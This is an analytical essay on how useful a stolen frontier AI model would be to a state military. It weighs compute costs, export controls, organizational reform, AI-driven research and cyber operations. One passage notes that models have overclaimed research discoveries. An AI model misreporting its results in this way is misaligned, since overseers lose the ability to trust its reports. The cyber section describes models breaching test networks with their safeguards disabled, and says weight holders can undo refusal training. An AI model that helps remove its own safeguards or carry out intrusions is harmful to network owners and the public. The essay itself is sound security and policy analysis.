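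China's stock of chips includes about 3 million dies that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC made for Huawei, which obtained them through a proxy company in breach of export rules. RAND estimates that their combined computing power is equal to that of about 1 million H100s. The Business Times gives a late-November rental price of $7.19 an hour for Nvidia's newer B300. One B300 can do the work of several H100s, so applying that price to each H100 overstates the cost.

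| Agents working at once | H100s needed | Share of a stock equal to 1 million H100s | Yearly rent, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 2,000 | 0.2% | $126 million |
| 100,000 | 20,000 | 2% | $1.26 billion |
| 1 million | 200,000 | 20% | $12.6 billion |

On these assumptions, compute would hardly stop China from giving a large planning staff all the agents it could use. It would become a serious constraint somewhere between 100,000 and a million agents, when the military would be taking chips that Chinese companies want for other things. A poor state would run short much sooner, because it might have no stock of chips and $126 million a year is a lot for a small defense ministry.

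The assumptions could easily be wrong by a factor of ten. A model might use more of its weights for each token, or agents might have to repeat most tasks several times before anyone could rely on the results. If each agent needed ten times as much computing power, ten thousand agents would need 2 percent of the stock of chips, a hundred thousand would need 20 percent, and a million would need twice the stock. The compute view is much stronger if a stolen model's military value comes from running many agents than if it comes from a few very good answers.

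### American and Chinese compute

In 2025, RAND put the American share of total compute at 77 percent and the Chinese share at 12 percent, a ratio of a little over six to one, though RAND rounds it up to ten in the same commentary. Elbaum (2026), in *The Pentagon's AI Edge Is Being Distilled Away*, gives a slightly narrower gap: the United States has about three-quarters of the world's high-end AI compute and China has 15 percent. Dotterrer, writing for the Modern War Institute, counts more than four thousand American data centers and roughly four hundred Chinese ones, but this count is a poor measure of computing power because data centers vary so much in size. He also notes that the largest American cloud companies outspend their Chinese counterparts five to one.

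Dotterrer reports that China has more than twice America's electricity generating capacity and is adding capacity fifteen times as fast. If a Chinese military data center runs short of something, it will probably be chips rather than electricity.

The size of China's chip shortage is hard to know because smuggling distorts the count. Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) estimate in *No Red Flags*, an article from the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips ended up in China. If an H100 draws about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, that is equivalent to about a million H100s, which would roughly double the stock in the table.

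Part of their evidence is public trade data. China reports importing 75 times as much server value from Taiwan as Taiwan reports exporting to China. Some of the gap arises because China records where goods were made, while Taiwan records their first destination. The category also includes ordinary, unrestricted servers. The prices are stronger evidence. The servers linked to Indonesia and Malaysia average $350,000 to $450,000 each, and the SemiAnalysis writers argue that only AI hardware costs that much.

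China can also buy some advanced chips legally. In January 2026, the United States stopped presuming it would deny exports of chips such as Nvidia's H200 and began reviewing them case by case under strict conditions, according to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*. Dotterrer points out that when the White House announced the change, eighteen of the world's twenty largest AI chip clusters relied mainly on chips of that generation.

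Horowitz's measure of financial intensity does not fit AI chips well. He treats a technology as easier to get if it has a large civilian market. AI chips have such a market, but the United States tries to keep one large group of customers out of it, so a rich state may have the money and still lack the chips. The same can be true of enriched uranium. Dotterrer doubts that the two are very similar, because AI chips are sold worldwide and export controls on them have proved porous.

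### What the PLA has tried to buy

Public tenders give some idea of what China's military wants. *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, an analysis by McFaul and Bresnick published by the Emerging Technology Observatory in April 2026, draws on thousands of AI-related procurement documents that the PLA issued over three years. In hundreds of them, the PLA sought advanced American-designed AI hardware.

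In May 2025, a PLA laboratory asked for sixteen Nvidia H100 chips, which US rules bar from sale to China without a license. It wanted them for research on how objects appear to radar and infrared sensors, using Chinese models with 70 billion and 32 billion weights. Another request, in July 2025, was for a server with H20 chips to simulate a "demonstration and verification system". A July 2024 request was for 10 million core-hours on a supercomputer, or about 1,100 processor cores running for a year, from a supplier that could also provide V100 or A100 chips through the cloud.

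McFaul and Bresnick conclude that greater access to American compute would probably strengthen China's military AI. The PLA could use American chips itself or adopt models that Chinese companies had trained on them. McFaul and Bresnick disagree with Nvidia's Jensen Huang, who has said that the PLA "simply can't rely" on American chips. They also acknowledge that they cannot tell from the documents how many American chips the PLA uses, and many of the tenders require domestic technology.

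These are small orders. Sixteen H100s have about 1.3 terabytes of memory in total, which is plenty for the two models the laboratory named but less than half of what a 3-trillion-weight model needs. To load a stolen frontier model of that size, the laboratory would have to buy more hardware or compress the model heavily. But the PLA may have much larger facilities that never appear in open tenders, so the documents are better evidence of shortages in ordinary units than of the whole military's computing power.

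A second study covers more years and finds the same demand. *How the PLA Continued Procuring Nvidia AI Chips After U.S. Export Controls* (Costello, 2026) examines more than 3,800 Chinese military and government procurement records and traces a network of 374 companies and institutions. More than 540 of the records name specific chip models, according to the publisher's announcement, WireScreen's *PLA Has Been Acquiring America's Most Advanced AI Chips* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *Chinese military has been acquiring Nvidia chips even post Washington export controls* reports that the buyers came from nearly every branch of the armed forces and included a cybersecurity unit that wanted A100 servers to run a password-cracking program.

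Costello found that export controls caused friction and shortages but did not stop the PLA from getting American chips. Buyers turned to intermediaries, shell companies and firms that rent out computing time. In some records, a "domestic" label on servers concealed the American chips inside them, so a tender that requires Chinese equipment is weaker evidence of self-sufficiency than it looks.

### The November 2026 rule on remote access

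Renting chips abroad was one of the main ways around US export controls. Ferreira (2026), in *China's Moonshot AI reportedly used Nvidia Blackwell chips for training Kimi K3*, reports the US government's charge that the Chinese developer Moonshot bought systems with Nvidia's advanced Blackwell chips and also rented time on foreign clouds. In November 2026, the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security set out to close the rental route with a rule that it says aims to keep companies from using data centers in third countries to get around limits on shipping chips (*BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology*, 2026).

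The rule took effect on November 19. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), anyone who exports or transfers advanced AI chips now needs a license if they know the chips will go into a data center that provides significant compute to companies headquartered in China or another country under a US arms embargo. "Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in the numbers it works on. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold is roughly 760 H100s, enough for 3,800 agents at five agents per chip.

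Data centers that share work over a network count as one. Those that already served such customers have 90 days to obtain a license. The rule also requires licenses for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, unless the buyer is American-owned. It formally abolishes the export-control category that the Biden administration created for AI model weights in January 2025. American export policy now depends much more on controlling chips than on controlling model weights.

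The rule's first reported effects were commercial. AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026), a news summary of the SemiAnalysis article, reports that $12.58 billion in AI cloud business has been delayed or canceled since the rule. Nanos and colleagues cite press reports that Nvidia told manufacturers to halt AI server shipments to four Southeast Asian countries and that banks paused loans for related projects. Supply had already been tightening. Downing (2026), in *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China*, reported in early November that Nvidia's partners faced a 51 percent non-Chinese quota and that a rack of B300s cost $2.8 million on the black market.

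Chinese developers expect delays. People familiar with the companies told The Business Times that the gap between Moonshot's major releases, usually six months, could grow to a year or more if it lost all overseas compute. Z.AI had hoped to release GLM-5.5 by the end of 2026, but the rule could push it into 2027. American developers' defenses against distillation also caused part of Z.AI's delay.

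All of these delays are in developing new models, which theft would let a state skip. Parekh (2026), in the newsletter *AI*, puts the American lead at nine months, up from between three and six. If that is right, the rule has made a stolen American model more valuable to China, because the best model China could otherwise run is further behind. The rule has also made chips scarcer for anyone who wants to run the stolen model.

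The second effect on the PLA would probably be indirect. Putting stolen weights and secret data in a rented data center in Malaysia would be a serious risk for a military, because the owner could inspect the machines or switch them off. The PLA would more likely use chips in China. Chinese companies that lose their foreign rentals will want those chips too, and SemiAnalysis expects them to move training onto them.

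### Ways around the limit

One obvious objection is that a consumer service has to answer tens of millions of people, while a military could reserve its model for a few thousand planners, analysts and programmers. The estimate above and the modest size of the PLA's orders support this objection for staff work. It is less convincing for uses that need an agent for every sensor, vehicle or enemy network. Dotterrer also stresses that militaries need models on ships, in aircraft and at forward bases, where the enemy may cut the link to any data center. Without that link, a model has to run on local hardware, and 38 H100s with their power supply and cooling are too large to fit in a drone.

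In a crisis, a government could also take computing power from civilian users. DeepSeek's limits on free accounts show that a Chinese company can cut civilian use quickly, although DeepSeek did this for its own reasons and nothing in Lim's account connects it with the armed forces. On the estimate above, a hundred thousand military agents would take only 2 percent of the stock, and few civilians would notice. Taking 20 percent would hurt the companies that build China's own models, which the PLA relies on. The tenders suggest that in peacetime PLA units cannot simply requisition what they want and have to look for suppliers and intermediaries like other buyers.

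Shrinking the model has the best evidence behind it. Engineers can store each weight in four bits instead of eight, which halves the memory, or distill the stolen model into a smaller one. Dotterrer reports that the compute needed for a given level of performance falls by about a factor of three each year, and that frontier capabilities reach consumer hardware within twelve months. At that rate, running a hundred thousand agents would take fewer than 7,000 chips after a year, down from 20,000. Z.AI's GLM-5.4, released in November 2026, has 750 billion weights and would fit on ten H100s. The company says it matches models with 2 to 3 trillion weights.

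A thief who waits for a stolen model to become cheap to run may find that free models have caught up by then. Shrinking the model right away instead requires some of the developer's know-how, and the smaller version may lose the ability that made the original worth stealing. Waiting still makes sense for a state that cares more about having a capability at all than about having it first.

The last option is to use Chinese chips. Running a finished model is easier for them than training a new one, since it doesn't require tens of thousands of chips to work in sync for months. McFaul and Bresnick note that DeepSeek and Alibaba have committed to using more domestic chips for inference. US officials estimated that Huawei could make at most 200,000 advanced AI chips in 2025. If each does roughly the work of an H100, a hundred thousand agents would need a tenth of one year's output, which a government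 could surely obtain.

Chinese chips would be harder to use. RAND estimates that matching 100,000 of Nvidia's B200s might take 300,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips, with more electricity and harder engineering. The thief's engineers would also have to adapt a model built for American chips and software. The "domestic" stock was partly foreign, because TSMC made the 3 million dies that RAND counted, and Huawei cannot rely on another such order. US chip controls may end this dependence on foreign suppliers sooner. Experts quoted in Deccan Chronicle's *US Chip Curbs Threaten to Derail China's AI Labs* (2026) expect the controls to restrict access in the short term but give Beijing another reason to develop advanced chips faster.

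For China, then, compute limits how widely the military could use a stolen model much more than whether it could use one. Money is a tighter limit for a state like rival B, which has only 4 points of it and fails under Horowitz's rule once running the model costs 5 points instead of 3. Under the gentler rule, which gives partial credit, B still rises from 40 percent of the full benefit to 80 percent, because theft cuts its bill from 10 points to 5. A state in B's position could run the model for only its most important staff.

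## The view that the model itself supplies most of the power

A frontier model does skilled work, so a state that steals one gains a large supply of programming, analysis and research, which it can direct at its own shortcomings. On this view, if that work is good enough, access to the model matters more than most of what the state had before the theft. The requirements that rival B have money and chips to run a stolen model, and that rivals A and C have organizations that can use one, rest on a different view, in which the model is equipment that is useless until people build something around it.

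### Who expects access to matter most

The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt argued a version of this view in early 2025, in *DeepSeek's success isn't much of an update on a smaller US-China gap*. DeepSeek's new models had persuaded some people that China was closer to the American frontier than they had thought. Greenblatt changed his mind very little, because he already expected China to steal the leading American models. He argued that American companies won't have adequate security in time if transformative AI comes soon. He also expected the United States to steal Chinese models if a Chinese company took the lead and kept its models private. The two countries would then be roughly equal, except in compute and perhaps in how well they used their models.

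He expected models that speed up AI research labor tenfold to have security no better than level 3 on a five-level scale, which a determined state could easily defeat. He thought models that outperform top human experts might get level 4, but that a rival would probably still steal them. He expected security to hold only for very superhuman models, partly because AI would have helped build their defenses.

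After such thefts, Greenblatt thinks the differences between states would come mostly from compute, the time each takes to adapt to the model, and skill in using it. He considers compute the most important, particularly because AI can itself speed up adaptation and use. The best-known advocate of access therefore also supports the compute view, and he concludes that export controls need to cover the chips that run models as well as those that train them. A reader who commented on the post asked who would win if two states had the same superintelligent model but one had ten times the compute and the other had five times the drones. If the models were equal, the outcome of the war might well depend on chips and factories.

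*Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority*, a 2025 opinion piece in The Cipher Brief, argues that the most valuable models to steal are those that companies have not released, including future products still in testing and specialized systems for AI research. China could use these models in its armed forces, in cyber operations or to produce training data for its own models. It could also distill them into smaller models that need fewer restricted chips. The argument's strongest point, and the one where the compute and organizational views are weakest, is that an unreleased model may be far ahead of anything the thief can download.

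Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness* that automated AI research could lead quickly to superintelligence, that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, and that China could gain that advantage because of weak security at the American labs. *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, turned similar ideas into a month-by-month story. In it, China steals the leading American model early in 2027 and uses it for research, but still trails because it has less compute.

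That date is still a few months away, but analysts already disagree about whether the scenario's pace was too fast or too slow. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks events are several months ahead of the scenario. He relies on *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), for which the evaluation group METR examined non-public evidence. By his summary, Anthropic's capabilities are advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. AI's contribution to research probably explains most of the increase.

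Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, concludes that the *AI 2027* scenario was much too fast. He compares estimates of the length of task, in human working time, that AI completes 80 percent of the time. The figures in *AI 2027* are 111 times what OpenAI found in its own internal work and 114 times what Google found. He finds the same problem in forecasts based on benchmarks. For September 2026, they imply that the best models could handle tasks of 26.7 hours, which is 133 times OpenAI's internal estimate, which works out to about 12 minutes.

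Both findings could be right. A lab might double its pace using AI that needs checking every few minutes. Naam also had no comparable data from Anthropic, which may be ahead of the other two companies. METR's estimate is hard for outsiders to judge because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

### The substitution argument

A frontier model can help the military that acquires it reorganize, because much of that work consists of reading, writing, programming and teaching. An aircraft carrier couldn't write deck procedures or train pilots, so people had to do that work, and navies that did it badly fell behind.

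A state that steals a model may have an air force and a navy that keep their maintenance records in incompatible databases. An AI agent running on the model can read the documentation for both, sample the records and write a program that translates one format into the other. It can test the program on old cases with known answers and send doubtful matches to a clerk. Once the records are joined, other copies of the model can draft a procedure for deciding which aircraft to repair first, test it in simulated campaigns and revise it where it fails. The model can then teach each maintenance officer the new procedure and answer questions at any hour.

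The thief would otherwise have needed contractors, staff officers and instructors to do this work. Horowitz counts the ability to make such changes as organizational capital, so a thief whose model makes them needs less of it. With enough chips, the thief can run many copies of the model at once and work on hundreds of databases and procedures in parallel.

The thief can also use the model for AI research. Copies could write training code, propose experiments and analyze the results, which would make up for some of the know-how missing from the stolen files. The thief might then build a successor before the stolen model became obsolete.

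This argument holds only to the extent that labor is what the thief lacks. It also requires a model that can do the work with little supervision, because a military that needs an expert to check every step has to find the experts first.

### What a model can do and what it cannot authorize

Some of the changes a military needs to make are tasks, most of which a capable model could do, while others are decisions that only people who hold the right office can make. The division below is an inference from Horowitz's theory, which predates the question.

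| Change | Work a model could do | What still depends on people |
|---|---|---|
| Joining two services' data | Match records, write and test the connecting software | Ordering both services to open their networks |
| New doctrine | Draft it, find contradictions, try it in simulations | Adopting it and making units follow it |
| Training | Tutor officers, set and mark exercises | Releasing officers from other duties |
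| Careers | Search personnel files for people with the right skills | Changing the promotion rules |
| Use of force | Propose targets and check them against the rules | Giving legal permission and answering for mistakes |
| Trust | Explain its advice and keep a record of its accuracy | Deciding to rely on it when lives are at stake |

The US Navy's carrier program depended on analysis as well as on legal changes and flying experience. A modern model could have simulated thousands of the Naval War College's carrier battles in an afternoon, and might have reached the college's conclusions within days. But Congress would still have had to pass the law that reserved carrier commands for aviators, and pilots would still have had to land real aircraft on Langley's deck. In Britain, better staff work would not have ended the Royal Air Force's control of naval aviation.

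A model could raise experimentation more directly than any of Horowitz's other measures of organizational capital. A narrow definition of the critical task is harder to change, because officers who believe that their service exists to fight gun battles will ask the model how to fight them better. Organizational age may matter as much as before, because established groups could use the model to write better arguments for keeping their budgets and promotions.

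However, a defense minister needs only a morning to order two services to share their data. Such orders often fail because compliance would take years of work, which lets a reluctant service blame the delay on technical problems. If a model could do the work in a month, the service would lose that excuse. The thief could also leave the old services alone and build a small new unit around the model, with its own promotion rules and no traditional way of fighting to protect. The unit would still need data and weapons that the old services control, but a dispute over access is narrower than a reform of the whole military, and a determined leader could win it.

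The objection that a model has no authority therefore weakens the substitution argument but does not refute it. A model makes reform easier and resistance harder to justify, but the state still needs a leader who wants the reform, and a leader who fears a more capable army may not want it.

### How much supervision the work still needs

AI has its best record in software, and connecting a military's systems is largely software work. According to The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written by AI*, the share of Google's new code written by AI rose from 25 percent in October 2024 to 75 percent, and human developers review the code. Agents and developers working together finished one complex code migration six times faster than was possible a year earlier. A migration moves software from one system to another without breaking it, which closely resembles joining old military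 databases.

Faster coding had not made Google DeepMind's research much faster by October 2026. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research and development, and found that humans remain involved even though some parts are becoming automated. According to the news site Decrypt's account of the report, about 88 percent of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute. DeepMind attributed Gemini 4 Argon's above-trend capability score to more compute and organizational investment, neither of which a thief would get with the weights.

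At the end of November, DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). The term covers AI that helps design, train and debug its successors. His claim is hard to reconcile with the October report, unless a factor can be major without yet changing the overall pace. The report is better evidence, because the lab prepared it as a risk assessment, while Kavukcuoglu was explaining a fast launch schedule to an interviewer.

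The 88 percent figure doesn't measure how much human time the code changes took. An engineer who gives one line of direction counts the same as one who writes half the change. But even a small human share can limit the gain. Suppose that connecting two databases takes 100 days, of which 80 are programming and 20 are meetings, checks and approvals. If AI cuts the programming to 5 days, the whole job takes 25 days, a fourfold improvement. Cutting the programming again, to a single day, saves only 4 more days. Most of the remaining time goes to the military's own procedures, so organization matters more after automation than before.

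The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan expects this pattern to last. In a September 2026 note, he argued that delegating tasks to AI is different from automating a whole process, and that neither guarantees faster progress. He wrote that AI can take over any task people understand well enough to specify, but that the work between such tasks is hard to formalize and stays with humans. Many software teams now have AI write nearly all their code. They ship somewhat faster, but they still need people, and he finds it unclear whether their users are better off.

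Narayanan was writing about companies. In a military, the work between tasks includes settling disputes between services and deciding when a plan is good enough to risk lives on, which seem at least as hard to specify as the equivalent work in a company. He also welcomes the human bottleneck because it keeps people in control. A ruler who feared losing a war more than losing control could remove some of the human checks to get faster results, but more errors would go undetected.

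The results also depend on the people who supervise the AI. Google's developers are very good at spotting bad code, and its software is modern and well tested. A military with few such engineers would get less from the same model and would often not know when it had failed. On the 2026 evidence, AI increases the output of competent technical staff much more reliably than it replaces them. A stolen model would therefore help a thief that has good engineers but is slowed by paperwork, while a thief without good engineers would gain less than the substitution argument predicts.

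### Can a model run the experiments?

The most careful test of this step is *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), which measured how well models design AI research experiments and draw conclusions from them. The model or human expert being tested only described each experiment. The same separate coding agent carried out everyone's experiments on one H100 chip, so programming skill made little difference. Each attempt had 40 hours of chip time to score as high as possible on one of eight problems, in areas such as choosing training data or making a model resist hostile prompts. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts and used the best human attempt on each problem as the standard.

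Claude Opus 5.5, the best of the 20 models, reached the same score as the experts with less than half as much compute, making it 2.3 times as efficient (95 percent confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). An average run cost $282, compared with $9,123 for a human expert. The leading models' efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025. Their final scores have improved more slowly, doubling every 14.6 months, so the recent gains have mostly been in how soon models reach a good result.

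Military experiments would give a model far less feedback. TasteVal's problems have clear scores, which usually take under ten minutes to compute. An army exercise might take months to prepare and produce one result that the two sides' commanders interpret differently. Jaffe and Sherburn tested something similar by hiding the scoring method on four problems. The efficiency of an earlier model, Opus 5.0, fell from 1.12 times the experts' to 0.54 times. With only four problems, the drop isn't statistically significant, and the comparison puts the model at a disadvantage because the experts could see the scores. Still, the drop is in the expected direction.

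The models were also worse than the experts at judging whether an improvement was real. In the strongest human attempts, the experts first measured how much results varied between identical runs, and later ignored any gain smaller than that. Fable 5.1, another leading model, rarely repeated an experiment to check that a gain was real. An army that made the same mistake could base a new doctrine on a single exercise that went well by chance.

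Simulation offers a partial solution, since a model can run a simulated battle thousands of times. But the results will be only as good as the assumptions about the enemy, and a military that has not fought for decades has little evidence to correct them with. The model should work best as a substitute where results come quickly and cheaply, as in supply, maintenance and software, and worst in testing how a force would perform in battle.

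### The thief's own AI research

A state with a strong AI industry might use a stolen model mainly to catch up in research. Jaffe and Sherburn's measure allows a rough estimate of the gain, because it treats skill in choosing experiments as a multiplier on compute. RAND's 2025 figures give the United States about 6.4 times as much compute as China. Suppose American labs have an unreleased model with a multiplier of 2.3, while Chinese researchers work at the level of the human experts.

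effective American lead before theft = 6.4 × 2.3 ≈ 15

effective American lead after theft = 6.4

If the multiplier doubled twice, to 9.2, the lead would be about 59 without a theft and still 6.4 with one. A better model is therefore more worth stealing, and the lead that remains after a theft comes entirely from chips, much as Greenblatt expected. The calculation is crude because Jaffe and Sherburn's multiplier concerns how long experiments take on a single chip, and they warn that running for longer is not interchangeable with having a bigger cluster. The calculation also covers only choosing and interpreting experiments, and leaves out other parts of research, such as deciding which problems are worth solving.

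When they put their trend into a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, the median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. They call this a naive extrapolation rather than a forecast. A thief would benefit from such acceleration only if the stolen model could sustain it, and the evidence on that is mixed.

Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, tested whether models could make a discovery on their own. They took a recent training technique, in which an AI teaches itself from its earlier mistakes, and asked models that had never seen the paper to find something equally good. The best attempts achieved 15 percent of the technique's gains, even with thousands of dollars' worth of chip time. The article's subtitle is "Not yet, but it will claim otherwise." A thief whose researchers could not check such claims might use scarce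 compute to pursue false discoveries.

This is an early result from a single technique. Jaffe and Sherburn found no wholly new component in the 540 model submissions they examined, but they found none in the human experts' submissions either. Much useful research consists of combining known methods and tuning them well, which models now do quickly and cheaply. A state that is behind also needs to invent less, since many of the ideas it lacks are already in use elsewhere. A stolen model would therefore probably help China's developers considerably, though they already have skilled researchers and large clusters. It would help a state with neither much less.

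### How much labor would the model have to replace?

In the battle-management example, rivals A and C had 4 points of organization each and failed after the theft because the demand was 7. All three rivals would succeed if the model lowered that demand to just below 4. Whether it could do so depends on how much of the demand is labor.

Let L be the part of the organizational demand that consists of labor and H the part that only people can supply. If the model does a share s of the labor, the demand falls from O = L + H to H + (1 − s)L.

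| Share of labor the model does | Demand if L = 4 and H = 3 | Demand if L = 3 and H = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7 | 7 |
| 50% | 5 | 5.5 |
| 80% | 3.8 | 4.6 |
| 100% | 3 | 4 |

If labor makes up 4 of the 7 points, A and C succeed once the model does more than three-quarters of it. If labor makes up only 3, they fail even when the model does all of it, because under Horowitz's rule a state must exceed the demand, and they only equal it. The two cases differ by one point of authority, trust or career reform. Nobody has measured any of these quantities for a real military.

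The gentler rule, which gives partial credit, is more favorable to the access view. With 4 points of labor and a model that does half of it, A and C would each get 80 percent of the full benefit, up from 57 percent. Current models might plausibly do half the labor in a military with competent engineers to supervise them. Greenblatt had in mind stronger models that can fully replace human experts. For those models, s approaches 100 percent, and whether A and C succeed depends only on H.

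## The view that the limit depends on the military use

In the battle-management example, rivals A and C gained nothing from the stolen model because each had 4 points of organization and the task required 7. A small unit could also use the same model to break into enemy computer networks. Suppose this use requires 1 point of money to run the model and 3 points of organization. All three rivals exceed both requirements. Rival A could have trained such a model itself, so theft only saves it money. B and C could not have paid the extra 5 points for training, so theft gives even C, which is poor and rigid, a capability it could not have built.

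A fourth view of AI theft holds that whether organization or compute is the tighter limit depends on the military use, because a stolen model can support many innovations, each with its own demands. The premises come from Horowitz, who in 2018 called AI an enabler and observed that some military uses would disrupt an armed force much more than others, but applying them to theft is an inference.

### Maven and the X-47B

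Scholars of innovation distinguish between sustaining and disruptive uses of a technology. Sustaining uses improve what a military already does, while disruptive uses change its main tasks, its careers or its force structure (the mix of units and equipment it maintains).

Horowitz's example of a sustaining use, in *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power*, is Project Maven, a US military program to develop algorithms that sort through drone video. An algorithm that picks out vehicles in hours of footage speeds up an analyst's work without replacing the analyst. The commander gets the same sort of report sooner, and fighter pilots and ship captains lose no standing.

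His contrasting example is the X-47B, an experimental drone that could take off from and land on an aircraft carrier autonomously. An armed, stealthy aircraft based on it could have operated where the danger was greatest. The US Navy instead funded the MQ-25, a drone that refuels crewed aircraft such as the F-35. Horowitz blamed bureaucratic politics and wrote that the decision might later look like an early warning if the American military fell behind. He saw a similar reluctance about drones in the US Air Force, which fighter pilots dominate.

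The promotion path through carrier aviation, which had helped the navy adopt the carrier in the 1920s, may have given senior aviators a reason to prefer the tanker. They also had a practical reason, since a fighter refueling other fighters cannot fly a strike mission. The case is therefore weaker evidence of resistance than Horowitz suggests. But it shows that the navy would accept a pilotless aircraft on its decks as long as the aircraft supported pilots. The tanker was a sustaining use and the attack drone would have been a disruptive one, although both need much of the same technology.

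A use can also be disruptive for one military and sustaining for another. A navy with few carrier pilots would have less reason to resist an armed drone. A thief might therefore find a given use easier or harder to adopt than the model's owner did.

### Seven uses of one model

The table applies Horowitz's two demands to seven uses of a stolen model. His theory suggests the order in which a thief would gain from them, but not when, and the order could change with a particular military's strengths.

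| Use | Hardware needed | Data needed | Reorganization needed | How soon a thief gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber operations | Chips to run the model; no weapons to build | Mostly what the unit collects as it works | Little, if expert units exist | First |
| Software writing | Chips in proportion to the number of programmers | The military's own code and manuals | Little, beyond more checking of code | Early |
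| Intelligence analysis | Chips on a secret network | Intercepts, images and reports, often split between agencies | Modest; analysts keep their jobs | Early in one agency, later across several |
| Logistics | Modest computing power | Accurate records of stocks, repairs and transport | Modest; services have to share records | Middle |
| Targeting support | Sensors and links to the units that fire | Current sensor data and lists of protected sites | Considerable; legal review and rules on who approves a strike | Middle to late |
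| Battle management | Data centers and networks that survive jamming | Live reports from every service | Very large; command authority and promotion both change | Late |
| Drone swarms | Thousands of drones and the factories to replace them | Flight trials and combat recordings | Very large, if drones replace crewed aircraft | Late |

Civilian demand explains part of the order. Companies pay for programming, network security and freight planning, so a military can hire people who know those jobs and copy working methods. Horowitz saw no close civilian counterpart to software that coordinates a battle at machine speed. He expected the lack of one to make the software harder for others to imitate and to lengthen the first user's lead.

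In targeting, a thief might get some useful data along with the weights. *Mind the Gap* (Khlaaf, West and Whittaker, 2024) argues that commercial models absorb personal information about civilians during training, and that a military could use it for surveillance and target lists. But such information is often wrong or years old, and a strike depends on where someone is now. The paper also describes AI companies fine-tuning general models for armed forces, which means training them further on military data. A thief would have to do the same with its own data. A military can evidently automate part of its targeting without a frontier model, since the paper notes that Gospel and Lavender, targeting systems that the Israeli military used in Gaza, were not general-purpose models. A better model also would not determine how many errors commanders will accept, and the paper connects the errors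 of those systems with heavy civilian casualties.

A frontier model is too big to fit in a small drone, so a thief would use it to write and test the much smaller control software that the drones in a swarm carry. Horowitz noted that companies and universities already had swarming algorithms in 2018. A military version would also have to adapt as the enemy shot drones down, and work with early-warning aircraft and satellites. The stolen model could shorten the programming, but the thief would still need to build the drones and decide which existing units to give up for them. A country that already makes drones in bulk and uses them in war would gain much sooner than the table indicates.

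### Why cyber operations come first

A cyber unit is small, its members are technical experts, and its work already consists of reading, writing and running code. A model can do parts of that work without changing who commands the unit or what it is for, and no other service has to give up a mission or share its files. The unit also finds out quickly whether an attempt has worked, and models run experiments best when feedback is quick.

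Such units already exist in the states most likely to steal a model. The head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said the centre had handled more than 200 incidents affecting critical infrastructure in the UK in the year to May 2026, according to RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure*. The centre believed about three-quarters of them were linked to states.

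The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has the best public measurements of what models can do in this field. It builds simulated networks, called cyber ranges, and records how far a model gets into them without human help. One of its earlier ranges, The Last Ones, has about 20 machines and 32 steps, and AISI estimates a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to complete it. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the range.

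By December, two OpenAI models had solved AISI's hardest range, Zero Energy, which has stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both succeeded in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest success took 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50 of compute, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). At that price, a thousand attempts would cost $50,000. A thief would still need enough chips to hold the model, but compute is a much weaker limit here than it is for running many planning agents.

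AISI ran the models with their cyber safeguards switched off, so the results overstate what an ordinary customer could do and are closer to what a thief could do. A developer can watch its customers, block dangerous requests and ban accounts only while it controls access to the model. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* explains that those protections do not carry over to published weights, and that anyone who holds the weights can often undo a model's training to refuse. Both points would also apply to stolen weights.

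The tests were easier than real operations in other ways. Thesis9 points out that no security team was watching the Zero Energy network and that a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. AISI's ranges have also had no penalty for setting off alarms. Detection can end a state's operation, expose similar ones and provoke retaliation. The results show that a model can get through a fairly well-secured network, but they don't show that it can avoid detection while doing so.

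### Why theft has become more attractive

Cyber ability is also a growing reason to steal a model. Andrew Lohn, who leads a research team on AI and cybersecurity at Georgetown University, made this argument in April to the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress. He testified in *Chinese Acquisition of AI Technology* (2026) that China's motives for stealing AI had been limited until recently but were growing because the leading models had begun to provide a tactical advantage, especially in cybersecurity. The year before, the company XBow had topped a leaderboard for reporting software flaws, ahead of every human.

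Restricted release makes theft more tempting. Anthropic had not made Mythos generally available when Lohn testified, so China could find out what it was capable of only by stealing it. The developers had also become targets because they held a list of thousands of unfixed flaws that their models had recently discovered. A thief could exploit that list without running a model, which would take even less compute and reorganization than using the weights.

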